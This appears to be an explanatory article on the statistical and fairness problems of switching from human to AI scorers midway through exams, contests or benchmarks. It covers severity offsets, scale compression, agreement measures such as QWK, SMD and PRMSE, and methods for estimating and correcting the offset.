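# Switching from Human to AI Evaluators Partway Through an Evaluation

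## What it means to change evaluators midway

For most of the history of exams, contests, peer review and AI benchmarks, people gave the scores. Organisers now often use an AI evaluator, meaning any software that assigns scores, ranks or verdicts in place of a person, from older essay-scoring engines to large language models. They sometimes make this switch after an evaluation has begun. Some scores then come from people and others from software, but the organisers still rank all the entries together or hold them to one pass mark. Entries that share a ranking or a pass mark form a comparison set.

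A score depends on both the entry and the evaluator. When the same evaluators score every entry, their habits affect all entries roughly equally. After a switch, a difference between an entry scored by humans and one scored by AI may come from the entries' quality or from the change of evaluator, and nobody can tell which from the two scores alone.

Changing evaluators midway can distort a trend even when all the evaluators are human. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe a firm whose staff watched recordings of job interviews conducted by its AI agent and scored how well the agent had worked. One reviewer worked alone until late May 2026, when a much stricter colleague joined. On the batches they both scored, their scores differed by 0.79 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average). The stricter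 scoring flattened the trend in the raw averages, which made the agent appear to have stopped improving. After correcting for who had scored what, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August.

### Kinds of switch

The clearest case is a switch within one round. For example, human graders score the first 500 scripts, the AI scores the other 500, and one ranking covers all of them. Two candidates with equally good work can then get different results because a human scored one script and the AI scored the other.

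In a switch between rounds, humans score one year's entries and the AI scores the next year's. All entries within a year are scored the same way, so they can still be ranked against each other. But comparisons between years may be unreliable, such as whether a school improved or whether last year's pass mark still represents the same standard. This question arose in Texas when the state moved its school exams from human graders to a system in which AI scores everything and people rescore a selected share.

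A gradual handover spreads the change over several rounds. In Zhang and Esposito's model, the distortion in the average is each evaluator's strictness times the change in their share of the work, summed across evaluators. Suppose the AI scores 8 points lower than the humans and takes over another quarter of the entries each round. The average then drops 2 points a round for four rounds, even if quality stays the same. This looks like a slow decline in standards, which is more believable than a sudden 8-point fall, so the error is harder to catch.

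Organisers may also add AI alongside the human evaluators. This can help. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) reports that averaging GPT-4's score with one human's raised the correlation with a second human's ratings to 0.83. But averaging also changes the evaluator. If the AI scores 8 points lower than the humans, every combined score falls by 4, even though no human has left the panel. The scale moves much less if the AI only flags scripts for a human to recheck and the human's score stands.

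### How two evaluators can differ

The most basic difference concerns the construct, the quality that the scores are meant to measure, such as writing ability. Two evaluators can use the same rubric and still reward different things. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), three language models marked 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Human marks correlated reliably with 5 of 33 surface features of the writing, such as vocabulary and readability, while the models' combined marks correlated with 20. Some of that gap is statistical, because averaging three models' marks reduces noise and makes any correlation easier to detect. The pattern also did not hold at one of the universities. The gap is still a reason to examine what an AI evaluator rewards before measuring how often it agrees with human evaluators.

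Evaluators who agree about quality can still use the scale differently. Severity is the tendency to score lower than others on the same work. Researchers were describing "high" and "low" raters by the 1920s, according to Saal (1980), and Eckes, in *Rater effects*, calls severity the most pervasive and damaging of the known effects. It also varies widely among AI evaluators. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models score 977 Brazilian essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human reference, and the harshest averaged 189 points below it.

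Scale compression means scoring weak work too high and strong work too low, so that scores bunch in the middle. All three models in the UK study did this. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by 2.5 to 3. The models scored work that humans marked below 50 about 12 points too high, and first-class work about 12 points too low. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines the same tendency in clinical scoring, where a screening programme most needs to get the extreme cases right.

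Some of this pattern would appear with any second evaluator. A script with a very high human mark probably had some luck with its marker, so a second, independent mark will tend to be lower. Sunkavalli tested for this on four sets of American school essays that each had two human scores, using one score to sort the essays and the other to check the AI. Compression was clear on two sets, absent on one and reversed on the other. It is common, but an organiser has to check for it on the actual task.

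Halo occurs when an evaluator's overall impression affects every sub-score, so a fluent essay gets high marks for evidence even if the evidence is weak. It may barely change the total score and still make the feedback unreliable, along with any rule that sets a minimum for each criterion. Halo is not clearly worse in AI evaluators than in human ones. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that the models showed more halo than most trained humans, but a check on the same essays and criteria reversed the result, and he considers the question open.

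### Four agreement statistics

To measure the effect of the switch, organisers need double scoring, in which humans and the AI score the same work independently. For example, on a scale of 1 to 4, humans might give four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the AI gives them 1, 2, 3 and 3.

- Exact agreement is the share of items with the same score from both: three out of four, or 75%. It is easy to explain and easy to inflate. If humans pass 90 entries out of 100 and the AI passes all 100, exact agreement is 90%, although the AI has distinguished nothing. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that on MT-Bench, a benchmark with three possible verdicts, correcting for chance took 34 to 41 percentage points off the agreement rates of AI judges. (Its explanation is that three equally common verdicts match by luck a third of the time. That covers only part of the drop: 80% agreement would still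 leave 0.70 after correction, and the paper puts the figure near 0.48.)
- Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. For each essay, take each score's distance from that evaluator's own average, multiply the two distances, and average the products. Then divide by both standard deviations: 0.875 / (1.118 × 0.829) = 0.94. Each evaluator's own average drops out at the start, so adding or subtracting a constant changes nothing.
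- Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) sets the squared disagreements against those that chance would produce. Here the only disagreement is one point on one essay, an average of 0.25. Pairing every human score with every AI score gives an average squared gap of 2. QWK is 1 − 0.25/2, or about 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A two-point miss costs four times as much as a one-point miss.
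- The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the difference between the two averages, divided by the spread of the scores. Ormerod (2025), in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, takes the spread as the square root of the average of the two variances, which here is 0.98. The averages are 2.25 and 2.5, so the SMD is −0.25. The minus sign means that the AI is harsher.

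### An AI that ranks perfectly and fails a quarter of the entries

Suppose an AI evaluator ranks entries exactly as the human panel would but scores each one 8 points lower. The scale runs to 100, and the cut score, which divides passing from failing, is 65. An entry that the humans would give 72 gets 64 and fails, as does every other entry they would have scored from 65 to 72. If the human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 12, about 26% of all entries would pass with the human panel but fail with the AI.

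The correlation is 1, and it would still be 1 if the AI took 30 points off every score. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that correlation can be close to perfect when agreement is poor, and should not be used as a substitute for measuring agreement. Exact agreement is 0%, which shows a problem but not its size, since it would also be 0% if the AI were off by one point everywhere. The SMD is −8/12, or −0.67, and gives both the direction and the size of the shift.

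QWK is the awkward one, because it moves, but not by enough to alarm anyone. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses a close approximation that shows what goes into it:

QWK ≈ correlation × 2 × SD(human) × SD(AI) / [SD(human)² + SD(AI)² + (difference in averages)²]

In the example this is 1 × 288 / (288 + 64) = 0.82. Uto calculates an average QWK of 0.75 between pairs of human raters on a standard collection of school essays, so an organiser who required only that the AI match human raters on QWK would accept this evaluator. The value also depends on how much the entries' scores vary. If every entry still loses 8 points, the value is 0.53 with a standard deviation of 6 and 0.93 with a standard deviation of 20.

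Other faults can produce nearly the same QWK. The table compares the 8-point shift with two of them. One AI halves the distance between each entry's score and the average of 70, and another gets the average and spread right but makes random errors.

| AI evaluator | Correlation | QWK | SMD | AI's standard deviation | Fails, though humans would pass it | Passes, though humans would fail it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
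| 8 points low | 1.00 | 0.82 | −0.67 | 12 | 26% | 0% |
| Compressed by half | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 6 | 0% | 14% |
| Random errors | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 12 | 9% | 9% |

The SMD measures the shift but not the compression. Comparing the two standard deviations shows the compression, and *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) uses the comparison for this purpose. Only the correlation isolates the random errors. None of these measures is enough on its own, and reporting all three requires no extra scoring once the double scoring is done.

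The importance of the shift depends on how the scores are used. If the contest has no pass mark and the AI scores every entry, taking 8 points off each score harms nobody because the ranking stays the same. But if humans score half the entries and the AI scores the other half, an entry worth 73 gets 65 from the AI and loses to an entry worth 66 that a human scored.

Real AI evaluators have correlations far below 1, but the effect at the cut score is just as visible. Sunkavalli's twelve models all had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation would have been almost no help in telling the harsh models from the lenient ones. With a cut score of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all essays passed under the human reference but failed under one of the harshest models.

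AI and human scores can also correlate highly while ranking the top candidates differently, because the correlation covers all candidates and most of them are not near the cutoff for selection. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) used AI to regrade Indian Physics Olympiad papers after the official results were out. In the first round of grading, correlations with the official totals ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Yet in a theory exam with 350 candidates, only 3 of the official top ten were in the AI's top ten. Revised instructions raised this to 7. In the final selection camp, where each candidate sat five papers, the AI's grades produced the same team of five as the examiners' grades both times.

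### Accuracy, interchangeability and fairness

Arguments about a switch tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the AI is as accurate as a human, meaning its scores come as close to the real quality of the work. The second is whether its scores are interchangeable with the human scores already given, meaning the people who scored the other entries would, on average, have given this entry the same score. The formal version of this property is measurement invariance, which has its own tests. The third is whether the organisers made the change fairly, which depends on what participants knew, whether the same rules applied to all of them, and whether they could challenge a result.

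An accurate evaluator doesn't guarantee a fair evaluation. Suppose the human panel in the 8-point example had been too generous all along, and the official rubric supports the AI's scores. The AI is then more accurate than the humans, but mixing its scores with theirs is still unjust to the people it scored. An organiser who switches to an excellent AI halfway through without telling anyone has also changed the terms on which people entered. If the organiser instead announces the AI in advance and uses it for everybody, the process may be fair even if the AI is a bad evaluator.

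The most common mistake seems to be treating evidence that AI evaluators are accurate as evidence that they are interchangeable with human ones. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness, using a questionnaire that researchers had built and validated with human raters. Scores from the models' ratings ranked the comments in much the same order as scores from human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But all nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median human did, and they treated the questionnaire's most extreme items, such as those on dehumanisation and violence, differently from people. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that validity established for human raters may not carry over to AI ones.

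### The human baseline

An AI need not match human scores perfectly, because humans do not match each other. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research on compulsory units in UK psychology degrees, where the correlation between two markers' scores was as low as 0.47 in one unit and as high as 0.93 in another. Humans also differ in severity. The paired human raters in Sunkavalli's American essays differed by only about 1% of the scale on average, while the two interview reviewers were 0.79 standard deviations apart. The same person's severity can also drift over time. It therefore makes sense to compare the AI's distance from a human with another human's distance from that same human, on the same work and with the same kind of panel.

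*Judge's Verdict* (2025) bases a test on this idea. A model must first correlate well with the human consensus. Its chance-corrected agreement with individual humans must then fall within one standard deviation of humans' agreement with each other.

Agreement between human raters is a baseline for the AI, not a ceiling, and it can make the AI look more accurate than it is. Studies often compare the AI with the average of two human scores. That average contains less error than a single human score, so the AI gets an easier target than either human had. Uto calculates what a model exactly as error-prone as one human would score against such an average. On the school essays it would score 0.81, compared with 0.75 for one human against another. A model that scored 0.78 would therefore exceed human agreement while being less accurate than a single human rater.

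The baseline also has to cover each statistic separately. On the American essays, Sunkavalli's best models reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.69 with one human rater, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the other human. The models were therefore close to the second human on ranking, and ahead on one set of essays. On severity, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15 to 33% of the scale. Part of the contrast with the humans comes from comparing the extremes of eleven models with a single pair of people, but on a comparable measure of spread, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans.

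## Choosing where in the process to switch

An unplanned switch probably comes partway through a queue, when the human graders run out of time or money. Switching there also does the most harm to individual entrants, because humans grade some of the entrants being compared and an AI grades the rest.

### A switch halfway through 400 entries

Suppose humans score the first 200 entries in a contest and an AI scores the other 200. The two halves are equally good, but the humans' scores average 70 and the AI's average 65. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The top 40 entries win.

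Forty entries score above the cutoff, which is about 80.7. This cutoff is 1.07 standard deviations above the human average but 1.57 above the AI average, so 14.2% of the human-scored entries reach it, compared with only 5.8% of the AI-scored entries. About 28 winners therefore come from the first half and 12 from the second, when equal treatment would have produced about 20 from each. About eight entrants in the second half lose a prize because of when their entries were scored, and about eight in the first half gain one.

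A gap of half a standard deviation is plausible, since the two human reviewers in Zhang and Esposito's interview data were further apart than that.

### Seven options

| Option | Cost | Who could lose | What the organiser learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the round with humans | Human pay for all remaining entries | Nobody, as far as the switch goes | Nothing about the AI, unless it also scores the entries unofficially |
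| Switch between rounds | Little | Entrants who face a pass mark from the human years | Little, unless the AI re-scores old work |
| Re-score everything with the AI | A small AI bill, and the human scores go to waste | Entrants whom the humans would have chosen | How the two evaluators differ on the entries humans had already scored |
| Randomise which evaluator scores each entry | Human pay for a share of entries | Whoever draws the harsher evaluator | The average offset |
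| Give every entry both | Full human pay plus the AI bill | Entrants whom the AI underrates, if its score counts | The gap on every entry |
| Hybrid scoring: the AI scores everything, and a human score replaces its score on a selected share | Human pay for that share | Entrants whose wrong AI score stands | The offset, if part of the share is random |
| Let the AI only screen or flag | Most of the human pay | Good entries that the AI screens out | What the AI catches, and what it misses if humans check its rejects |

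For an organiser who can afford it, the best default seems to be to finish the round with human evaluators and have an AI score the same entries for comparison. The AI scores add little to the cost, and no entrant's result depends on them. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images each, then had both graduate students and GPT-4o grade the captions. The human grading took three students an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480. The AI grading cost $11.67, and writing and running the script took a day.

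When the switch comes between rounds, the main danger is a fixed pass mark. With the averages above and a pass mark of 65, 69% of entries would pass in the human year and 50% in the AI year. Having the AI re-score some of last year's work would reveal this difference. Testing programmes already re-score old work to check whether human graders have become stricter. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) notes that comparing human with automated scores raises the same issues.

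Re-scoring cannot detect a change in the entrants, though. Almog and colleagues randomly told each participant that either a human or ChatGPT would judge the captions. People who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters versus 229) in less time. They also appeared nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, based mainly on pasted text. Their captions were 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations worse than others of the same length, whether humans or the AI graded them. Next year's entries may therefore differ because entrants know who is judging.

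Re-scoring everything with the AI removes the offset from the ranking but can still produce different winners. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) compared several methods of AI adjudication on the same 378 wargame submissions. The average probability of success ranged only from 0.67 to 0.77 across methods, but the methods reversed between 5% and 12% of a rule-based baseline's rulings. Noise in the AI judges accounts for some of these reversals. They ran in both directions, so the net change in passes understated them. Re-scoring is much easier to defend before any results are released, because afterwards the organiser has to retract some of them.

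Having both a human and the AI score every entry saves no money, so the reason to do it is quality. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide from the American testing organisation ETS, describes two common arrangements. The AI's score can count towards a weighted average, or it can serve as a check that triggers another human score when the human and AI scores differ by too much. ETS generally prefers averaging when the evidence for the AI is good, because it makes scores more reliable, and suggests the check when the evidence is less clear. If only some entries get a second score, the organiser must choose between counting the extra scores, which makes some entrants' results more reliable than others', and ignoring them, which wastes information.

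Hybrid scoring is cheaper. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires that human scorers receive at least 25% of English-language responses on the state's school exams. Unusual responses and those on which the software has low confidence go to humans. This routing seems sensible because the agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) reports that the software did not perform well on the low-confidence responses.

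A hybrid system still mixes evaluators within a comparison set. If a random quarter of the 400 entries went to humans and the 5-point gap remained, about 17 of the 40 winners would come from that quarter, instead of the 10 expected without the gap. The organiser also needs to send humans some responses at random, because low-confidence responses show little about how the AI evaluates ordinary ones.

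The last option leaves the decision with people. Devfolio's *How we built an AI hackathon judge* describes a system that reads each project's code, checks it against the team's claims and cites the files where the two differ. A human panel then picks the winners. Devfolio, which runs a hackathon platform, argues that human attention becomes uneven as a queue grows, while the AI applies the same policy to late projects as to early ones. Devfolio expects the AI to fail mainly by looking in the wrong place. The company is describing its own product and gives no error rates, but the division of labour is plausible.

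Screening is riskier than flagging because humans never see the entries the AI rejects. Suppose the AI rejects the lower half of the 400 entries, and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human scores, about the level of Sunkavalli's models on Brazilian essays. If scores follow a bell curve, the humans would never see 6 or 7 of the 40 entries they would have scored highest. With a correlation of 0.8, they would miss fewer than one on average.

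### What random assignment does and doesn't fix

Suppose the organiser of the 400-entry contest had drawn lots to decide which 200 entries the AI would score. Any difference in quality between the two halves would then be due to chance, so the difference between their average scores would estimate the offset directly. The standard error of that estimate is 10 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1 point, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 7 points.

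The draw doesn't help the entrants who end up in the AI-scored half. Each entry had an average chance of 10% beforehand, but afterwards the chance is 14.2% in the human-scored half and 5.8% in the AI-scored half, and the winners still split 28 to 12. Knowing the offset helps these entrants only if the organiser corrects the scores before announcing results, and the correction may be wrong. If the organiser adds back 3 points when the true offset is 5, the human-scored half would still have 23 or 24 of the 40 winners.

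Almog and colleagues avoided the problem by ranking captions only against others with the same assigned evaluator and paying a bonus for the top 30% in each group. The contest could likewise award 20 prizes to each half. This requires no estimate of the offset and works even if the AI compresses the scale. The drawback is that one half may by chance contain more of the best entries, though each half would usually contain between 17 and 23 of the true top 40. When the halves follow arrival order, separate prizes are much harder to justify because they penalise whichever group was stronger.

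### Why arrival order matters

Late entrants may differ in quality from early ones. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) analysed 28,086 conference papers and found that early submissions had higher scores and acceptance rates than last-minute ones. The correlations were small, between 0.05 and 0.08, but even a small difference in quality can distort the estimate of an offset that is only a few points. If entering in the later half of the contest had a correlation of −0.077 with quality, the later entries would be about 1.5 points worse on the example's scale. Comparing averages before and after the switch would then give an AI offset of 6.5 points instead of 5, and correcting by 6.5 points would overcompensate the late entrants.

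Human graders can also become more or less severe as they work through a queue. Pei, Wang and Li (2023) found in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* that assignments graded later received lower scores, harsher comments and more complaints from students. A Georgetown University blog post on the research, *unintended consequences of order of grading*, puts the difference at 3 to 4 points out of 100. Canvas, the teaching software in the study, sorts work by surname, so students late in the alphabet were usually at a disadvantage. When graders worked from Z to A, the disadvantage moved to students early in the alphabet, which is good evidence that position in the queue was responsible. Pei and colleagues recommend randomising the order.

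The human evaluators may be different late in a round. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the correlation between the committees' scores fell as late reviews arrived, but the estimates were too uncertain to be strong evidence on their own.

### Estimating the offset after an unplanned switch

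If the work still exists, the organiser should have both evaluators score a sample of it, which is far more informative than any analysis of the original scores. When this is impossible, as with unrecorded live interviews, two methods from economics can provide some of the same information.

Regression discontinuity compares entries just before the switch with entries just after it. According to *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019), it relies on entries close to the cutoff being comparable in every relevant way except the treatment, which here is the evaluator. This assumption is plausible if the switch came at an arbitrary point and entrants didn't know about it. It fails if entrants rushed to submit before the AI took over, or if the organiser changed the rubric on the same day. An unusual cluster of entries on one side of the switch would be a warning sign.

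The method also needs many entries. With 25 on each side of the switch and a standard deviation of 10, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so a 5-point offset couldn't be distinguished from zero. The organiser could instead fit a straight line through all 200 scores on each side and measure the jump between the lines at the switch. This allows for a steady trend in quality, but the margin of error is about 4 points, twice what random assignment would give.

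Even a precise estimate is limited in what it covers, because *The Local Randomization Framework for Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) explains that researchers usually estimate only the average effect at the cutoff. If the human graders had become harsher by the end of their queue, the jump would understate how severe the AI was compared with their earlier scoring. The estimate could also miss scale compression, which can leave the average jump at zero.

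Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group that never switched. Suppose a contest moves its software track to the AI in the second month and keeps humans on its design track. The average score falls from 80 to 67 in software and from 40 to 36 in design. Subtracting the design track's 4-point fall from the software track's 13-point fall leaves an offset of 9 points. This estimates the average effect on the entries that the AI scored, and it is right only if software scores would also have fallen by 4 points under human evaluators.

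Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Organisers can check whether the two tracks moved together before the switch, but *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that this isn't proof, since the trends may diverge afterwards. The assumption also depends on the scale, as *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) emphasises. The design track's scores fell by 4 points, or 10%. If software scores would also have fallen by 10% without the switch, they would have reached 72, and the AI's offset is 5 points instead of 9. Organisers can't tell from the four averages whether to assume an equal fall in points or in percent.

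Neither method can identify the entrants who lost a prize because of the switch. That would require knowing how the other evaluator would have judged each entry.

### Whether evaluators may ever change within a comparison set

Some hold that the same evaluators must score everyone being compared, however difficult that is. Others accept a switch once the organiser has linked the scores by converting one evaluator's scores to the other's scale. They argue mainly that human panels already mix strict and lenient graders, and that no large exam could run otherwise.

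Both sides can cite the EU General Court's *VI v Commission* (2022). A candidate for an EU post in customs scored 109.5 out of 180, below the pass mark of 113. She argued that the selection board had not been stable, because the two assessors at one of her interviews had seen only some of the candidates. The court restated the rule that a board's membership should stay the same throughout the tests as far as possible. But it treated stability as a means to equal treatment and objective marking, and accepted that coordination between examiners can sometimes achieve both.

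The European Commission said it had provided training, shared marking grids, regular meetings and weekly statistical checks of examiners' marks. The court annulled the decision against the candidate because the Commission couldn't prove that this coordination had taken place as described. Only 10 of 38 board members had signed the attendance sheet for the final meeting, and neither of her two assessors was among them. All the examiners were human, so the ruling does not establish that a statistical correction can replace coordination when one evaluator is software, but it suggests that an organiser who relies on such a correction should keep the evidence for it.

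The comparison with human panels is weaker than it looks. ETS advises assigning responses to graders at random and suggests limiting how many of one candidate's answers any grader scores. Differences in severity then partly cancel out. If graders' severity varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, and ten different graders each score one of a candidate's ten answers, the effect on the candidate's average has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. An AI that is 5 points harsh on all ten answers lowers the average by the full 5 points. With a mid-queue switch, arrival time also determines which candidates get the harsh evaluator, and arrival time may be related to quality.

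Linking can remove that 5-point offset, but it can't make two evaluators reward the same qualities, so many individual results may still change even if the average adjustment is correct. How much this matters depends mainly on whether the AI and the humans disagree more than two humans would, and whether they disagree mostly on particular kinds of work.

The permissive view seems right in principle, since fairness doesn't require the same person to read every entry. But its conditions are demanding. The organiser has to show that both evaluators measure the same quality, estimate the offset between their scores from randomly assigned or double-scored work, and correct the scores before announcing the winners. An organiser who runs out of graders at entry 200 will rarely have done any of this, and should either finish with human graders or re-score the whole set with one evaluator.

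## Scoring the same work with both evaluators

When both evaluators score the same work, a difference between their scores can't come from the quality of the work. The comparison can still mislead, depending on which entries the organiser picks and what the evaluators know when they score them.

### Setting up the comparison

1. Decide what result would justify the switch before anyone sees a score. ETS advises everyone with an interest in the outcome to agree on the thresholds beforehand. Otherwise they may settle on thresholds that the AI happens to meet.
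2. Draw a random sample of real entries. The earliest entries are the easiest to get, but the Florida Department of Education's *Scoring of B.E.S.T. Writing in 2023–2024 and Beyond* (2023), a presentation on the state's school writing tests, describes such samples as unrepresentative.
3. Add extra entries from small groups and from around the cut score. A random sample may contain too few of either to reveal a problem.
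4. Hide each evaluator's scores from the other. In Texas, the people who score a random tenth of exam responses don't see the software's scores. The AI's input should likewise leave out any human marks or comments.
5. Get a second, independent human score on part of the sample. The Texas Education Agency requires one for a quarter of the short answers that go to humans and for all of the essays. These second scores supply the human baseline.
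6. Test the AI on entries that played no part in tuning it. Texas uses 70% of its human-scored responses to build its scoring models, 15% to combine them and 15% to evaluate the result.

With a language model, tuning includes rewriting the prompt. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could replace human annotators. The models passed in 35% of cases with one standard prompting method, and in 47% when a pass with any of up to five methods counted. No single method passed in more than 41%. Some of the gain may be luck, because each extra prompt is another chance to pass. An organiser should therefore choose the prompt using one set of entries and run the test once on another.

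An organiser who later retunes the AI on newer entries needs two test sets. Florida's plan requires retrained software to meet the criteria on both the original test set and a new set from live exams. The original set shows whether the software still follows the original reading of the rubric.

The extra entries in step 3 distort the overall figures unless the organiser corrects for them. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023) show this in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, using responses scored 0 or 1. In their example, 80% of responses originally scored 1. A second rater gives a 1 to 90% of those and to 40% of the rest, and kappa (which equals QWK when there are only two possible scores) is 0.50. If the organiser picks responses for re-scoring so that 90% of them originally scored 1, kappa drops to 0.41, although nobody has changed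 how they score. The second rater's average is then 0.85, compared with 0.90 for the original scores, so the second rater looks harsh. If only 70% originally scored 1, the second rater's average is 0.75, compared with 0.70, and the same rater looks lenient.

Weighting the responses corrects the overall figures. In the 90% sample, each original 1 should count as 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89 responses, and each original 0 as 0.2/0.1, or 2 responses. The second rater's average then returns to 0.80, the same as the original average.

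Weighting doesn't help an organiser who looks only at the entries near the cut, because some of them are there partly through luck with the first marker. The organiser should select these entries using one human's scores and compare the AI's scores with a different human's, as in Sunkavalli's check for compression.

### The usual acceptance criteria

The most widely used criteria date from 2012, when Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed guidelines that included three limits:

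- QWK between AI and human scores of at least 0.70
- QWK no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans
- SMD between −0.15 and 0.15

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain the 0.70 limit in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. Squaring a correlation of 0.70 gives 0.49, so the AI accounts for roughly half of the variance in human scores. The other half is error, so 0.70 is a modest standard for an evaluator that decides results alone. The other two limits seem to be conventions. ETS defends all three limits partly because testing organisations have used these or similar ones without serious problems, but it also says that no single threshold suits every test.

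Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for automated scoring that complements human scoring in high-stakes tests. Meeting them is not enough to justify replacing the humans partway through a comparison set. If two humans' scores had a QWK of 0.75 with each other, the compressed AI from the earlier example would meet all three criteria, even though 14% of all entries pass with the AI but fail with the humans.

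An SMD of 0.15 can also matter. If scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 12, an AI that is too harsh by that amount takes 1.8 points off each entry. With a cut score of 65, about 5.6% of all entries would then fail with the AI but pass with the humans. In the 400-entry contest, about 23 of the 40 winners would come from the human-scored half and 17 from the AI-scored half.

Texas applies these limits and also requires that, on short answers, the software's exact agreement with humans be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the humans' agreement with each other. This comparison slightly favours the software, because Texas compares the software's scores with the final scores, which an expert settles when two humans disagree, but compares the humans' original scores with each other. All of the spring 2024 reading and writing items met the state's criteria.

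### Predicting error-free human scores

Human scores contain error, and QWK penalises the AI for failing to reproduce it. Researchers at ETS have proposed PRMSE, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, as an alternative. It compares the AI with the "true score", the average that a response would get from an unlimited number of human raters:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between AI and true scores) / (variance of true scores)

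A value of 1 means the AI predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every response the overall average.

A sample with two human scores per entry is enough to estimate PRMSE, even though nobody can observe true scores. Suppose the variance of human scores is 144 and the average squared gap between two equally severe humans is 72. Half of that gap, 36, is the error variance of one human, so the variance of true scores is 144 − 36, or 108. If the average squared gap between the AI and one human is 60, then 36 of it is the human's error and 24 is the AI's. PRMSE is 1 − 24/108, or 0.78.

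Casabianca and colleagues also give a version that separates the AI's faults. In slightly rearranged form, with every correlation taken between AI scores and true scores, it is:

PRMSE = correlation² − [difference in averages / SD(true)]² − [correlation − SD(AI)/SD(true)]²

PRMSE differs among the three faulty evaluators in the earlier example, although all three had a QWK between 0.80 and 0.82. If the human panel's scores in that example contain no error, PRMSE is 0.56 for the AI that scores 8 points low, 0.75 for the one with compressed scores and 0.60 for the one with random errors.

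ETS suggests a minimum PRMSE of 0.70 for any use of AI scores, and about 0.95 if they replace human scores without any other change to the scoring. A switch within a round is such a replacement, so all three evaluators fall short of the 0.95 minimum. ETS would set the minimum between these values according to the stakes, the AI's share of the total score and how much other evidence supports the AI scores. It considers 0.75 acceptable for a high-stakes writing test that averaged each AI score with a human one.

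PRMSE also has weaknesses. The last term in the formula is zero when the spread of the AI's scores equals the spread of the true scores multiplied by the correlation between them. Tuning an AI for the highest PRMSE therefore compresses its scores. If an AI with the minimum PRMSE of 0.70 has this spread, and scores follow a bell curve, only 6.3% of its scores reach the level that 10% of true scores reach. Entrants scored by the AI would have trouble winning a prize against entrants scored by humans.

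PRMSE also changes little when the AI and human evaluators differ in severity. Casabianca and colleagues altered the AI's scores on one item of an English test taken by 11,532 school students. When the AI's average differed from the human average by 0.175 standard deviations of the true scores, PRMSE had fallen only from 0.986 to 0.955. An organiser who adopts PRMSE should therefore also keep the SMD limit.

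The same experiment suggests that a threshold can't guarantee a particular effect on results. In the shortest version of the test, where the item contributed 8.7% of the possible points, adding random error until PRMSE reached 0.46 left 90% of students at the same performance level as under human scoring. Stretching the AI's scores until PRMSE reached 0.68 left almost 99% at the same level, about as many as with the original AI scores. Shifting the AI's scores uniformly gave a nearly identical PRMSE of 0.66 but left only 92% at the same level.

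Casabianca and colleagues mention another item with a QWK of 0.86, an SMD of 0.01 and a PRMSE of only 0.25. The low PRMSE is hard to explain as a fault that QWK missed, because a QWK of 0.86 would imply a PRMSE of at least 0.43 if all three figures were calculated from the same scores on the same responses. It may come from rounding or from a small double-scored sample. In the main experiment, only 568 students had two human scores, and an organiser with far fewer should treat a PRMSE estimate with caution.

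### The alternative annotator test

A different approach is to test whether the AI would make a better panel member than one of the humans. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed such a test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one human at a time and compares that person and the AI with the remaining humans. Suppose three humans score an entry 3, 3 and 4, and the AI gives it 3. When the third human is left out, the AI matches the other two and the third human is one point away, so the AI wins. When the first human is left out, the AI and that human gave the same score, and the tie counts as a win for both.

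This gives the share of items on which the AI does at least as well as the human, and the share on which the human does at least as well as the AI. The AI beats that human if its share is significantly higher than the human's share minus an allowance. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the humans, after correcting for running several tests at once.

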